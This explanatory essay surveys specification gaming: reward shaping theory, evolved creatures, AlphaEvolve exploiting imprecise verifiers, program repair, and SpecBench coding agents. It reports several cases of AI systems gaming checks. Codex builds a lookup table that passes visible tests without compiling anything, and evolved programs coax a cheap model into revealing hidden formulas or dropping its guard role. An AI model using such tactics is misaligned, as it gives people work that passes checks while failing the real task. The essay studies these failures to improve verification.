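The oldest of these cases led to a general remedy. In *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, Randløv and Alstrøm (1998) trained an agent to balance a simulated bicycle and ride it to a goal. At first they rewarded the agent for riding towards the goal but didn't penalise it for riding away, and it rode around the starting point in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres. Klassen (2016) quotes their description of this in the lecture slides *Policy invariance under reward transformations*.

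When the bicycle rides in a circle of radius r with the goal outside it, it gets 2r closer to the goal during half of each lap and 2r further away during the other half. If the reward is proportional to the distance gained, with no penalty for moving away, a lap of radius 50 metres earns credit for 100 metres. Riding straight to a goal 1,000 metres away earns credit for 1,000 metres once, so a bicycle that completes more than ten laps earns more than one that reaches the goal.

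The obvious fix is to penalize riding away from the goal as much as riding toward it is rewarded. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999) turned this idea into a theorem in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*.

### Potential-based shaping

The designer first chooses a *potential* Φ, a function that gives every state of the environment a number. For the bicycle, Φ might be minus the distance to the goal. When the agent moves from state s to state s', it receives a bonus on top of its ordinary reward:

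F(s, s') = γΦ(s') − Φ(s).

Here γ is the *discount factor*, a number between 0 and 1 that reduces the weight of later rewards. A reward t steps in the future is multiplied by γ^t. With γ = 1 there is no discounting, and the bonus is the change in potential.

Consider a run through states s_0, s_1, ..., s_T with γ = 1. The bonuses add up to

[Φ(s_1) − Φ(s_0)] + [Φ(s_2) − Φ(s_1)] + ... + [Φ(s_T) − Φ(s_(T−1))] = Φ(s_T) − Φ(s_0).

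Every potential in the middle appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so it cancels (a telescoping sum). If the run is a closed loop, s_T and s_0 are the same state and the total is zero for any choice of Φ, so the agent can't gain extra reward by going in circles.

A small example shows how this differs from an ordinary bonus. A boat can go from A to B to C. From C it can either cross the finish line, which earns 10 points and ends the race, or go back to A. Every move subtracts 1 point. The designer wants to give 5 points for reaching a target at B.

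The simple method gives the boat 5 points every time it moves from A to B. The potential-based method sets Φ(A) = −5 and Φ = 0 everywhere else. The move from A to B then still earns 0 − (−5) = 5 points, but the move from C back to A earns −5 − 0 = −5. The table shows the total for a boat that starts at A and makes some extra laps before finishing.

| Extra laps | No bonus | 5 points at every passing | Potential-based bonus |
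|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7 | 12 | 12 |
| 1 | 4 | 14 | 9 |
| 2 | 1 | 16 | 6 |
| 10 | −23 | 32 | −18 |

Without a bonus, each extra lap loses 3 points, so the boat should finish at once. A bonus for every passing turns that loss into a gain of 2 points per lap, so the best policy is to circle for as long as possible. With the potential-based bonus, each extra lap loses 3 points again. A boat that goes straight to the finish earns the same reward under both bonuses, so a designer who tested only such runs would see no difference.

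### Why the ranking of policies stays the same

The last column of the table is the first column plus 5 in every row. The same holds in general. With discounting, the bonus at step t counts γ^t times, and the sum still telescopes:

Σ γ^t [γΦ(s_(t+1)) − Φ(s_t)] = γ^T Φ(s_T) − Φ(s_0).

If the potential is zero wherever an episode ends, the first term on the right disappears. It also shrinks to nothing in an endless episode with γ below 1, as long as Φ stays within fixed limits. Either way,

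total with the bonus = total without it − Φ(s_0).

The subtracted number depends only on where the agent starts. This holds for every run, so it also holds for the average when the environment is partly random. Every policy's expected total from a given start therefore shifts by the same amount, and the ranking of all policies stays the same, not just the choice of the best one.

Klassen gives the proof in a form that looks at single decisions. Let Q(s, a) be the highest expected total available after taking action a in state s. It satisfies the Bellman equation, which splits that total into the next reward r and the best total from the next state:

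Q(s, a) = E[r + γ max Q(s', a')],

where E is the average over possible next states and the maximum is over the next action a'. Subtract Φ(s) from both sides, then add and subtract γΦ(s') inside the brackets:

Q(s, a) − Φ(s) = E[r + γΦ(s') − Φ(s) + γ max(Q(s', a') − Φ(s'))].

This is the Bellman equation for the problem that includes the bonus, with Q(s, a) − Φ(s) in place of Q(s, a). Φ(s) is the same for every action available in s, so the bonus doesn't change which action is best.

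When γ = 1, the proof assumes that every policy eventually reaches a final state where no more rewards are available. If a time limit ends an episode after 150 steps and Φ at the last state isn't treated as zero, a policy can gain by being in a high-potential state when time runs out, even if it never reaches the goal.

Ng and colleagues also proved a converse, that any bonus without this form makes a worse policy look best in some environments. Such a bonus is therefore unsafe unless the designer knows more about the environment. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) later extended the result in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, giving a full description of the changes to a reward that leave the best policies unchanged.

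Under the converse, some other bonuses can still work. Dharna and colleagues include an account by Whidden, a programmer who trained an agent to explore the game Pokémon Red by rewarding it for screens unlike any it had seen. This bonus depends on the agent's past, so it isn't the difference of a fixed potential. The agent soon settled in a corner of the first town where moving water, flowers and passers-by kept producing new screens. Whidden then raised the threshold for counting a screen as new. No theorem guaranteed that this would work, but the agent went on to explore the rest of the map.

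### Applying the remedy to subgoals

Potentials can also reward subgoals. One of the test problems of Ng and colleagues was a grid on which an agent had to pick up four numbered flags in order and then reach a goal, which makes five subgoals. Klassen gives the potential as

Φ = −((5 − n − 0.5)/5) × t,

where n is the number of subgoals completed and t is an estimate of the steps needed to reach the final goal directly, without collecting the flags. If t is 40, Φ is −36 at the start and −28 after the first flag, so with no discounting each flag pays 8 points. An agent can't put a flag back, so it collects each payment only once.

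In the StarCraft battles, the potential could be minus the enemy's combined health and shields. Agents would still earn points for damage, but they would lose the points for shield damage when the shield grew back. *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards* contrasts a direct reward, which gives the current value of Φ at every step, with a potential-based one, which rewards improvement in Φ. Under the potential-based reward, a robot arm that lifted the brick and then held it would earn the lifting bonus once and, with γ = 1, nothing more for holding it.

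In CoastRunners, by contrast, OpenAI's agent trained on the game score alone, and circling earned more points than finishing the race. Adding a potential for progress around the course would not change which behavior earned more. The designer would first have to replace the score with a reward for finishing, and only then add a potential to make finishing easier to learn.

### When the final objective is wrong

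The theorem preserves the original reward's ranking, including any mistakes in it. Evolved creatures show such mistakes especially clearly because the search gives each creature a single score for its whole trial, with no step-by-step rewards.

Lehman and colleagues recount how Karl Sims, in work published in 1994, tried to evolve simulated creatures that could move across land. Evolution shaped both their block-built bodies and the networks that controlled them. Sims scored each creature by its average ground speed over ten simulated seconds. The search produced tall, rigid creatures that fell over, some of which somersaulted to keep moving, instead of creatures that used legs or crawled like snakes.

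A tall creature can easily score well by falling over instead of walking. If a thin pole of height h falls over without its foot slipping, its centre moves h/2 sideways. Over ten seconds, its average speed is h/20 per second, so a pole twice as tall scores twice as much without moving a joint. Sims fixed the test by letting each creature settle before scoring began, which removed any energy stored in its starting posture.

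A later experimenter, Peter Krcah, bred creatures to jump and first scored them by the greatest height their centre of gravity reached. Most runs produced creatures about 15 cm tall that jumped about 7 cm, but some produced tall towers that stood still. Krcah then scored the height reached by whichever block had started closest to the ground, which a motionless tower can't raise. Some of the new creatures scored nearly ten times better, but they were long poles with a heavy head that kicked off, fell head first and swung the foot up into the air. A better measure might be the height of the creature's lowest point at each moment, since a toppling pole always has one end near the ground.

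Even a sensible measure can fail if the simulated physics is wrong. Some of Sims's swimming creatures twitched small body parts very fast. This built up errors in the simulator's arithmetic, which drove the creatures through the water at impossible speeds.

Reinforcement learning also has faulty final checks, including one in the same StarCraft benchmark. Jakob Foerster told Dharna and colleagues about early experiments without shaping rewards, in which the results kept improving as hoped. When the researchers watched the battles, they saw that the agents had learned to run out of the area in which they controlled their units. The game's built-in AI then took over and was good enough to win. Removing the intermediate rewards had ended one exploit, but the agents were still rewarded for a win regardless of who was playing. The designers changed how the boundary worked so that the built-in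 AI no longer took over.

A more recent NetHack agent was supposed to reach the Oracle, a character who lives several levels down, but it often passed the success check without leaving the first level. Klissarov and colleagues had trained the agent with extra rewards based on a language model's judgments of what progress in the game looks like, and it passed the check in an unprecedented 40% of attempts. On the first level, the agent hunted for a monster called a yellow mould and ate it. This made the agent hallucinate, so every nearby monster changed its appearance at random on each step. Eventually one of them looked like the Oracle, and the agent passed because the check only tested whether the Oracle's symbol was next to it.

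Earlier agents had not found this trick. Klissarov and colleagues suspect that the extra rewards helped their agent explore better and so reach rarer parts of the game. If so, good guidance towards a badly checked goal made the exploit more likely, and rewriting that guidance in potential-based form would not have fixed the check.

### When the potential gives no useful guidance

The theorem is about which policy is best, and a learner may still fail to find that policy. For example, a potential that is the same in every state satisfies the theorem, but with γ = 1 the bonus is zero on every step, so the agent still has only the original, rare reward to learn from.

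Klassen notes that the ideal potential is the highest total reward the agent could still earn from each state. The agent could then judge an action by its immediate reward plus bonus, with little need to plan ahead. Computing that potential requires solving the problem first, so in practice designers use rough estimates such as the distance to the goal.

Using a rough estimate as the potential can mislead the agent. Suppose the bicycle's goal is across a river and the only bridge is a kilometre upstream. If the potential is minus the straight-line distance to the goal, the agent earns bonuses all the way to the near bank and then loses some of them whenever it heads for the bridge. The theorem guarantees that crossing the bridge is still the best policy, but the agent may not get through the kilometre of penalties often enough to learn this.

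In *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, Wiewiora (2011) studies a family of standard algorithms that keep a running estimate of each action's value. He compares a learner that receives the bonus with one that doesn't, but whose initial estimates are higher by Φ(s). Given the same experience, both learners change their estimates by the same amounts and choose their next actions with the same probabilities, so a potential is equivalent to a first guess at how good each state is.

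If these initial estimates are too low, Wiewiora notes, the time an agent needs to reach a goal even once can grow exponentially with the number of states and actions. If they are too high, an agent in an environment without randomness needs only polynomial time, because every state it tries turns out worse than expected and it moves on to others.

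## Mathematical constructions: tolerances, sampled conditions and trivial objects

Mathematicians can usually define the object they want exactly, so they are less likely to test the wrong property than someone who designs a reward for a simulated robot. But the verifier often tests a condition slightly weaker than the definition, because a standard floating-point number holds about 16 significant digits and code can evaluate a function at only finitely many points. A search can then find objects that satisfy only the weaker condition.

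Many documented examples come from AlphaEvolve, the Google DeepMind system that set the circle-packing mark of 2.635. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano, Tao and Wagner, 2025) describes running it on 67 problems, mostly in analysis, combinatorics and geometry.

### How AlphaEvolve searches

A language model rewrites programs, and a deterministic evaluator, usually written by the user, scores them. In the mode the team used most, each program is a search method. It gets a fixed time, such as 100 seconds, to improve on the best object found so far, and is scored on the best object it finds. Calling the language model is slow, but the resulting program can try millions of objects quickly.

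This also means that the verifier checks far more candidates than there are programs, so even a one-in-a-million false pass is likely to turn up. A program that moves towards higher scores may find one much sooner than random sampling would.

According to Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026), AlphaEvolve slightly improved on the best known result for 23 of the 67 problems, matched it for 36, and fell short on the other eight. Gómez-Serrano told the magazine that an expert could have obtained any one of the results in a few months, whereas the team needed a day or two. These results are constructions, so they show that a value is achievable but not that it is the best possible.

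### Equal distances up to a tolerance

Paul Erdős asked whether every convex polygon has a vertex with no four other vertices at the same distance from it. A counterexample would be a convex polygon in which every vertex has four others at the same distance from it. Tao (2025), in the blog post *math discovery at scale*, reports that the team's first verifier accepted distances as equal if they agreed to high numerical precision. AlphaEvolve soon placed many of the points in almost the same spot, so the verifier counted their distances as equal.

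A constructed example shows how this works. Put eight points on a circle of diameter 1, four bunched together at one end of a diameter and four at the other, with neighbours in each bunch a distance s apart. Points on a circle always form a convex polygon. From the last point in one bunch, the distances to the four points opposite are approximately

1, 1 − s²/2, 1 − 2s² and 1 − 4.5s².

If s is one millionth, the largest and smallest of the four distances differ by only 4.5 × 10⁻¹². A verifier with an absolute tolerance of 10⁻⁹ treats all four as equal and does the same at every other vertex, so the polygon passes as a counterexample. An exact check rejects it because the distances are all different.

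Making the tolerance relative to the distances wouldn't help, since they are all close to 1. It has to be relative to the square of the polygon's smallest feature. Dividing the difference by s gives 4.5s, which still shrinks to zero as the points merge, while dividing by s² gives 4.5 however close the points are.

For their repair, Georgiev and colleagues scaled each polygon to diameter 1, measured how far the four best-matching distances from a vertex were from equal, and divided the result by the square of the shortest side. AlphaEvolve then found polygons in which every vertex has three others at equal distance from it, which mathematicians already knew to exist, but found none with four.

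Even with the tolerance set to zero, a check in floating-point arithmetic can miss small differences. With s at one billionth, the four distances differ by less than 10⁻¹⁷, and ordinary floating-point arithmetic would typically round them all to the same number, though the rounded points might then fail a strict test of convexity. Tao recommends exact arithmetic or interval arithmetic instead. Interval arithmetic keeps a lower and an upper limit for every number, rounding the lower one down and the upper one up so that the true value always lies between them. Two distances whose intervals don't overlap must be different, but overlapping intervals don't prove that the distances are equal. Interval arithmetic could therefore expose the fake polygon but could not confirm a real counterexample, which would need exact algebra.

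Sometimes it is easier to restrict the candidates. One of the 67 problems is to find how often a given number of points can lie on a given number of lines, and rounding makes it impossible to tell whether a point is on a line or just beside it. Georgiev and colleagues allowed only points with whole-number coordinates and lines with rational slopes and intercepts, so the code could decide every case exactly. But some arrangements of points and lines can't be drawn on such a grid, so the search could never find them.

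### Conditions tested only at sample points

Many problems ask for a function that meets a condition everywhere, such as never falling below zero. Georgiev and colleagues name this as a typical leak, because the code tests the condition only at selected points. Take the function

f(x) = cos(20πx)

for x between 0 and 1. It equals 1 at 0, 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 1, so a verifier that samples those 11 points finds it comfortably positive. Halfway between neighbouring samples it is −1, and it is negative on half of the whole range. Doubling the number of intervals exposes this function but not cos(40πx). Random sample points would expose both almost immediately, but a thousand of them would have only a 0.1% chance of hitting a dip one millionth wide.

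A verifier can rule out such dips if it knows how fast the function can change. Suppose the slope is never steeper than L, and two samples a distance h apart have the values a and b. Between them,

f(x) ≥ (a + b − Lh)/2.

With samples 0.1 apart, sampled values of 1 and a slope limit of 5, the function can't fall below 0.75, so it is positive throughout. The slope of cos(20πx) reaches about 63, which gives a lower bound of −2.1, so the verifier does not certify it. Passing the check now guarantees that a function is positive, but the check may also reject a steep function that is positive. Finer sampling can fix that.

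#### Triangles in graphs

Georgiev and colleagues needed such a bound for a problem about graphs, which are networks of points joined by edges. The aim was to find how small the share of triangles can be when a graph has a given share of all possible edges. AlphaEvolve had to supply 100 graphs. The evaluator plotted each one as a point, joined these points with straight lines and measured the area underneath, which the search tried to minimise. The area soon fell below that under the true curve, which Razborov had already worked out.

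The true curve bulges above a straight line drawn between certain densities. For example, a large graph with half of all possible edges can be triangle-free, and one with two thirds of them must have at least 2/9 of all possible triangles. The straight line between those two points gives 0.111 at the midpoint, but Razborov's formula gives 0.119, so the verifier was giving credit for graphs that can't exist.

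The repair relies on the fact that as the share of edges rises, the minimum share of triangles can't fall and rises by at most three times as much. The new evaluator drew a flat line to the left of each plotted point and a line of slope 3 to the right, then took the lowest line at each density. In the example, this gives 0.222 at the midpoint, which is much too high, but adding more graphs brings it down towards the true value without going below it. With this score, the search converged to the correct curve. The team noticed the original mistake because they knew the answer, but on an unsolved problem they could have mistaken the original score for a discovery.

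#### Integrals and moving shapes

The first problem the team attempted involved integrals, which the evaluator estimated numerically. AlphaEvolve could propose any function, and it always ended up with a highly irregular one that exploited errors in the estimate and got an impossibly high score. In a cruder example, a rule estimates the integral by averaging the function at ten sample points. A function that equals 1 within a millionth of each point and 0 elsewhere then appears to have an integral of 1, when the true value is about 0.00002.

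Georgiev and colleagues write that they would now allow only bounded step functions, which are constant on each of a fixed set of equal intervals. Code can integrate these exactly by adding up rectangles. They didn't test this restriction on the original problem, but it led to improved bounds on several closely related ones.

The moving sofa problem asks for the largest flat shape that can move around a right-angled corner in a corridor of width 1. AlphaEvolve proposed a path as a list of positions and rotations at sampled moments, so a verifier that checked only those moments could miss a piece of the sofa passing through the wall between them. Tao explains that the team counted only the parts of the sofa that they could prove stayed inside the corridor at all times. AlphaEvolve then came within 0.02% of the known best shape.

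For a three-dimensional version, the conservative calculation gave a volume of at least 1.81, compared with an ordinary estimate of 1.84. Even the conservative figure for the new sofa is larger than the estimated volume of the better of two earlier designs, about 1.77.

#### Errors that grow

A tiny error can also change a score greatly. One problem asks for a function that stops changing sign as close to zero as possible, and whose Fourier transform (a description of the function as a mixture of waves) does the same. The score is the product of their last crossing points, and lower is better. Georgiev and colleagues built functions from polynomials with double roots, where the curve touches zero without crossing it. If a rounding error hides a very slight dip below zero at such a root, the verifier misses two crossings far from the origin.

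Their best listed function has 12 prescribed double roots and a score of about 0.3216. If the curve dipped below zero at the outermost root, the correct score would be about 22.5. The team compared a fast floating-point verifier, which they describe as leaky, with a slower one that used exact fractions. A fast verifier can be adequate during a search if an exact one checks the top candidates afterward, but false passes may already have displaced better candidates.

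#### Testing only some sizes

When a construction should work for every size n, the tested sizes are samples too. In one experiment, Georgiev and colleagues prompted AlphaEvolve to write a program that tiles an n × n grid, for any n, with as few rectangles as possible under certain rules. The evaluator scored only values of n that were perfect squares. They report that the program was optimal for perfect squares and inconsistent for other sizes.

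Large test sizes don't always prevent a search from satisfying the verifier without solving the problem. In a problem about sums and products, AlphaEvolve's sets slightly beat the expected growth rate for primes around a billion. The team concluded that the advantage came from the relatively small size of the sets and would become negligible as the sets grew.

### Why a smooth score helps, and what it lets through

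Another problem is to arrange seven infinitely long cylinders of radius 1 so that each touches all the others. A solution has 21 touching pairs, but counting those pairs gives a search little guidance because randomly placed cylinders almost never touch exactly. Nearly every arrangement scores zero, and moving two cylinders closer together usually doesn't change the score.

Georgiev and colleagues instead used the sum, over all pairs, of

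(2 − distance between the axes)².

Two of these cylinders touch exactly when their axes are 2 apart, so only a true solution has a total of zero. Every small move towards contact lowers the total, which gives the search a direction. The team found that this worked faster and more successfully than they expected a count to. With seven cylinders, the total fell to about 10⁻²³ in two hours, but with eight it never went below 0.003.

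A smooth score also gives credit for near misses, so the verifier's tolerance matters. If the total for eight cylinders is 0.003, no single distance is wrong by more than about 0.055, so a verifier that allowed errors of 0.06 would accept the cylinders as touching. An exact arrangement probably doesn't exist, because its 26 adjustable numbers would have to satisfy 28 equations.

A low score also doesn't always mean that a solution is close. In the "happy ending" problem, the search tries to place points so that no k of them form a convex polygon, and the score counts the polygons that appear. With 17 points and k = 6, AlphaEvolve got the count down to one. Mathematicians have proved that any 17 points, with no three in a line, contain at least one convex hexagon, so the count cannot reach zero.

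The formula for the distance between two axes creates another loophole, because it divides by the sine of the angle between them, which is almost zero when the axes are nearly parallel. At an angle of 10⁻⁸ radians, a rounding error of 10⁻¹⁶ before the division becomes an error of about 10⁻⁸ in the distance. The square of that error, about 10⁻¹⁶, is ten million times the final total of 10⁻²³, so a search could lower its score by selecting favourable rounding errors. To prevent this, Georgiev and colleagues required all the contacts to lie inside a cube with sides of length 100.

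Smooth penalties for breaking a rule need similar care. Suppose two squares of side 1 lie side by side in a box, and the score to minimise is the length of the box plus λ times the area of overlap. Shortening the box by t forces an overlap of t, so the score is

2 − t + λt.

If λ is below 1, the best-scoring "packing" puts one square exactly on top of the other. For their packing problems, Georgiev and colleagues chose the penalty so that no locally best arrangement could contain overlaps. In a problem about sets of whole numbers, they made the penalty for a single violation at least as large as the maximum reward for the set's size, so only a valid set could have a positive score.

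### Trivial objects that hold a search in place

A search can also settle on a trivial object that the verifier has scored correctly. Sidorenko's conjecture is an inequality about how often certain patterns appear in a large network, and a uniform network satisfies it with equality. If the conjecture is true, no network can do better than equality, so a search for violations tends to end at the uniform network, much as a packing search can settle on a grid.

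Georgiev and colleagues added a penalty for networks that were close to uniform and, for a conjecture about polynomials, a penalty for resembling the known best examples. They found no counterexample to either conjecture, and both may be true. Unlike the polygon repair, however, a penalty on nearly uniform networks could in principle steer the search away from a real counterexample, because such networks are legitimate candidates, while nearly merged vertices are a numerical trick. The search may also move just outside the penalised region and stay there.

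### A language model inside the evaluation

In two experiments, the evaluation depended on answers from a language model. In the first, programs had to identify hidden mathematical functions and could pay to ask simple questions of a model that had access to them. Scoring one program took hundreds of calls, so Georgiev and colleagues used a very cheap model. They instructed it never to reveal the function completely, but some programs evolved to phrase their questions so that the answer sometimes included the formula. The best programs then differed mainly in how quickly they could get the model to reveal it.

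The team fixed the leak by treating any reply other than "yes" or "no" as "yes". That stopped the model from revealing a formula in one answer, but many of its answers were still wrong. The final programs beat versions that couldn't ask questions, though less reliably than the team had hoped.

The second experiment was a logic puzzle with three guards, one truthful, one lying and one whose honesty depended on the question. Programs could ask two yes-or-no questions before choosing a door, and the best prize was $110. AlphaEvolve quickly found a strategy that wins $110 every time if the guards follow their rules. The strategy averaged only $83 because the cheap models playing the guards often answered its complicated questions incorrectly.

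Later programs used simpler wording, and then told the models to drop their roles and answer truthfully. One program that did this got the full $110, although it would fail in the intended puzzle because a lying guard would still lie. The verifier had scored a correct strategy too low and then given a wrong one a perfect score. Ordinary code could apply the guards' rules, which are plain logic, if the programs asked their questions in a formal notation. That would remove both errors, but the programs could no longer ask questions in free-form English.

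### From a good score to a proof

Strict inequalities are often easy to certify. If a packing requires two centres to be at least 2 apart, and the computed distance is 2.000001 with an error of at most 10⁻¹², the condition holds. Exact equalities have no such margin, so they need a further argument that a true solution exists near the computed one.

The kissing number is the largest number of equal spheres that can touch a central one without overlapping. AlphaEvolve raised the best known lower bound in 11 dimensions from 592 to 593. The evaluator added up the overlaps, and once the total was below 10⁻²⁰, Georgiev and colleagues could prove that an exact arrangement exists. For another problem about spreading points evenly over a sphere, they accepted errors below 10⁻⁸ and left the proof to future work, so those results are less secure, including the ones that beat the published bounds.

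*Verifier-guided discovery of exact high-order mimetic operators with large language models* (2026) concerns formulas that approximate derivatives on a grid while preserving certain identities from calculus. The language model chooses only the structure of a formula, and ordinary code solves for its coefficients. A separate verifier tests the result. For selected formulas, another step replaces the decimals with exact fractions, which code can substitute into the identities without rounding. A coefficient of 0.142857142857, for instance, might become 1/7.

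A construction that should work for infinitely many sizes needs a general proof. AlphaEvolve found small Kakeya sets, which contain a line in every direction, in three-dimensional spaces built from prime numbers. Google's Deep Think model derived a proof and a formula for their size, and in one case another system, AlphaProof, translated the proof into Lean, a language with its own proof checker. In four dimensions, the proof was too hard for AlphaProof, so Georgiev and colleagues checked it by hand. Google Research's *AI as a research partner* treats a computer-checked proof or expert certification as essential for any mathematical discovery made by AI.

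A search can have a high pass rate under a very strong verifier and still make no progress. *Improving Analytic Constants via Interpretable AI-Guided Lean Proof Refinement* (2026) describes a search for a better value of the Korenblum constant in which every value needed a Lean proof. In a comparison run with ShinkaEvolve, the evolutionary framework that BES also builds on, 88 of 103 programs passed, but all 88 proved only the published value that the run had started from. The language model had made cosmetic edits to the original program and left the structure of the proof unchanged. This was a single run without access to tools, so it is weak evidence about evolutionary search in general.

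### A packing checker with no tolerance

Sander's circle-packing project from September 2026 used a much simpler safeguard. The checker shared no code with the solver that the language model kept rewriting. If both had used the same faulty overlap test, the checker could have accepted overlapping circles from the solver. The checker calculated the sum of the radii itself and allowed no overlap and no circle outside the square.

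If a tolerance allowed circles to overlap by one millionth, each radius could grow by about half a millionth, which would add roughly 0.000013 to the sum of the radii for 26 circles. Sander's result was within 0.000001 of the record, so the tolerance alone could have produced an apparent record.

With zero tolerance, rounding can make a valid packing fail. Circles of radius 0.1 and 0.2 with centres 0.3 apart touch without overlapping, but standard floating-point arithmetic gives 0.1 + 0.2 as 0.30000000000000004. Sander dealt with this by shrinking each solution slightly, so that rounding errors count against the candidate, not in its favour as they would with a tolerance. Reducing every radius by one part in a trillion, for instance, would remove the false overlap and lower a sum of 2.635 by less than 0.000000000003.

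Sander credits the separate checker with preventing the language model from gaming the evaluation. Separate code prevents shared bugs, but it would not correct a misunderstanding of the problem written into both programs, or stop a solver from interfering with the checker's files. The strongest protection is that anyone can recheck a packing without running the solver, because a packing is a list of centres and radii. Packomania, the website that keeps the records, accepted all ten new ones.

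## Program repair and coding agents: passing the tests without fixing the program

A program is harder to recheck than a packing, because it has to work on inputs nobody has tried yet. Its verifier is usually a test suite, which runs the program on a fixed set of inputs and compares the outputs with the expected ones.

*Automatic program repair* uses a test suite to score a search for a fix. The user supplies a faulty program and some tests, at least one of which the program fails, and the repair tool edits the program until it passes them all. GenProg, one of the best-known tools, uses an evolutionary search that deletes statements or copies them from elsewhere in the same program.

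### What GenProg's repairs did

According to Lehman and colleagues, the sorting program that returned an empty list came from an evaluation of GenProg at MIT Lincoln Labs. A human programmer asked to fix a sorting program would be unlikely to return one that discarded the numbers, so the people writing the tests had no reason to check for that.

In the experiment where a candidate deleted the target files, the perfect scores appeared suddenly after several generations. The researchers found the cause only when they inspected the programs, which were still plainly broken. In another project, the score limited each program's processor time. GenProg produced programs that slept forever, which kept them within the limit because a sleeping program does no computation. A limit on elapsed time would have stopped them. In each case the researchers changed the score or banned the behaviour, and eventually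 got working repairs.

### How many accepted patches were correct

Researchers shared these stories because they were surprising, so the stories don't show how often repair goes wrong. Qi, Long, Achour and Rinard (2015) studied how often it does in *An Analysis of Patch Plausibility and Correctness for Generate-and-Validate Patch Generation Systems*. They analysed the published patches from GenProg and two related tools, RSRepair and AE, for real bugs in open-source C programs to see which patches were correct. They called a patch *plausible* if the patched program gave the right output on every test input.

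GenProg's developers reported fixes for 55 of 105 bugs, but only 18 of those bugs had a plausible patch and only two had a correct one. For AE, the figures were 54 reported, 27 plausible and three correct. Many implausible patches were counted as fixes because the evaluation scripts were faulty. Some scripts checked whether the program exited normally and ignored its output. The plausible but incorrect patches passed because the tests were too weak.

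The overwhelming majority of the patches were equivalent to a single change that deletes functionality. Qi and colleagues then built Kali, a tool that can only delete functionality. It produced at least as many correct patches, and at least as many plausible ones, as each of the three earlier tools.

Deleting code is an easy way to pass a weak test suite if no test checks what that code does. Suppose an image viewer crashes on files with an overlong comment. The suite contains one such file, which must open without a crash, and ten ordinary files, which must display correctly. No test checks the comments. Deleting the statement that reads comments passes all 11 tests. The proper fix, which checks a comment's length before reading it, also passes all 11, so the test results give the search no basis for preferring it.

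The deletion is also much easier to find. A program with 1,000 statements has 1,000 possible single deletions, but about a million ways to copy one of its statements to another place. If ten deletions and one insertion pass the suite, a random deletion passes 1% of the time and a random insertion about once in a million. A search that tries both equally often will find a passing deletion about 10,000 times as often as the passing insertion.

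### Measuring the gap in coding agents

Language models now write much larger programs than GenProg's patches, and their users often can't read all the code. *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) measures how much test results overstate the quality of such programs. In each of its 30 tasks, a coding agent (a language model that can edit files and run commands) has to build a whole system from a written specification. The systems range from a parser for the JSON data format, at about 1,500 lines, to an operating system kernel, at about 110,000.

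The agent can see one set of tests and use it to improve the program. Each of these visible tests tries a single feature. A second set, the held-out tests, combines the same features, and the agent never sees it. For a database, the visible tests check separately that it can join two tables, group rows and filter the groups, while a held-out test may do all three in one query. The specification requires the features to work together, and a reference program passes both sets. The measure is

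gap = share of visible tests passed − share of held-out tests passed.

Zhao and colleagues used three harnesses, the software that gives a model its tools. Codex ran GPT-5.2-Codex, Claude Code ran Claude Opus 4.6, and OpenCode ran several other models, including DeepSeek-V4-Pro, Kimi-K2.6 and Qwen3-Coder. An outer search loop decided which version of the program to work on next:

- AIDE branches out from the version with the highest visible score.
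- Linear revises one program again and again and returns the last version.
- Autoresearch also revises one program, but keeps the best version so far.

Across about 2,000 runs, most settings had nearly perfect visible scores, but held-out scores varied widely. Claude Code's gap between the two scores was roughly 43 to 48 percentage points with all three loops. Codex had its best held-out score with AIDE and its largest gap with Autoresearch, but OpenCode had its largest gap with AIDE, so no loop was reliably safer. Longer searches didn't close the gap, and in several settings the worst gaps grew.

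Larger programs had larger gaps. The 90th-percentile gap, which nine runs in ten fell below, rose by about 27 points for every tenfold increase in the length of the reference program. The worst gap was 21 points on tasks under 10,000 lines and 100 points on tasks over 25,000. But length is a crude predictor of the gap (R² = 0.21).

In one of the worst cases, the task was to write a C compiler, a program that translates C code into machine instructions. Codex ran the visible test programs through GCC, an existing compiler, and stored the results in a 2,900-line table. Its "compiler" looked up each input in the table and produced a program that printed the stored answer. It passed 97% of the visible tests and none of the held-out ones. Earlier in the same run, Codex had written a real compiler of 7,900 lines that passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the held-out ones. AIDE chose the table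 over the real compiler because it compared only their scores on the visible tests.

The genuine compiler fails more than half of the held-out tests, even though its gap is only 10 points. A program that does nothing passes no tests in either set and has a gap of zero. The gap measures how misleading the visible score is, but the held-out score is the better guide to which program to keep.

### Ordinary error also produces a gap

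Honest mistakes also produce a positive gap, so Zhao and colleagues go too far in treating any such gap as a sign of gaming. Suppose every feature of a program works 95% of the time, independently of the others. Tests of one feature then pass 95% of the time, and tests that need four features pass 0.95⁴, or 81%, of the time, which is a gap of 14 points without any shortcut. If the latter tests needed ten features each, the gap would be 35 points.

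Zhao and colleagues' own inspection of the programs supports the same conclusion. Deliberate exploits such as the lookup table were rare. Many more programs had features that worked separately but not together. In one database, separate pieces of code handled joining, grouping and filtering, with no shared record of which columns existed. It passed every visible test but only 35% of the held-out ones, because the grouping code couldn't find columns that a join had added. The researchers say this was not deliberate.

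In another case study, Claude Opus 4.6 had built a 186,000-line C compiler under human supervision, using GCC's large test suite instead of the SpecBench tests. The compiler passed 97.8% of the visible SpecBench tests and 83.3% of the held-out ones. Gaming the visible tests can't explain this 14.5-point gap, because the model wasn't working from them. Almost all of the gap came from invalid programs that the compiler should have rejected, such as one that passes three arguments to a function that takes two. GCC's suite contains only valid programs, so no test during development had checked for this.

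Weaker models, as measured roughly by their scores on the general knowledge test MMLU, had larger gaps than stronger ones. Ordinary error would also produce this pattern.

To help separate the causes, Zhao and colleagues added tests of combined features to the visible set and left the held-out set unchanged. On one database task, the gap fell from 35 points to 9, which suggests that the agent could combine the features but hadn't done so because the visible tests didn't require it. That task has only 11 held-out tests, so each is worth 9 points. On the C compiler the gap grew by 25 points, and on several other tasks it barely changed, probably because combining the features was hard.

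The cause of a false acceptance may not matter much to someone who needs a working compiler. GenProg had no intention to deceive, but the tests still wrongly accepted its empty list. The cause does matter when choosing a fix, because forbidding shortcuts doesn't help an agent that is trying to solve the problem and failing.

### Tests that no honest program can pass

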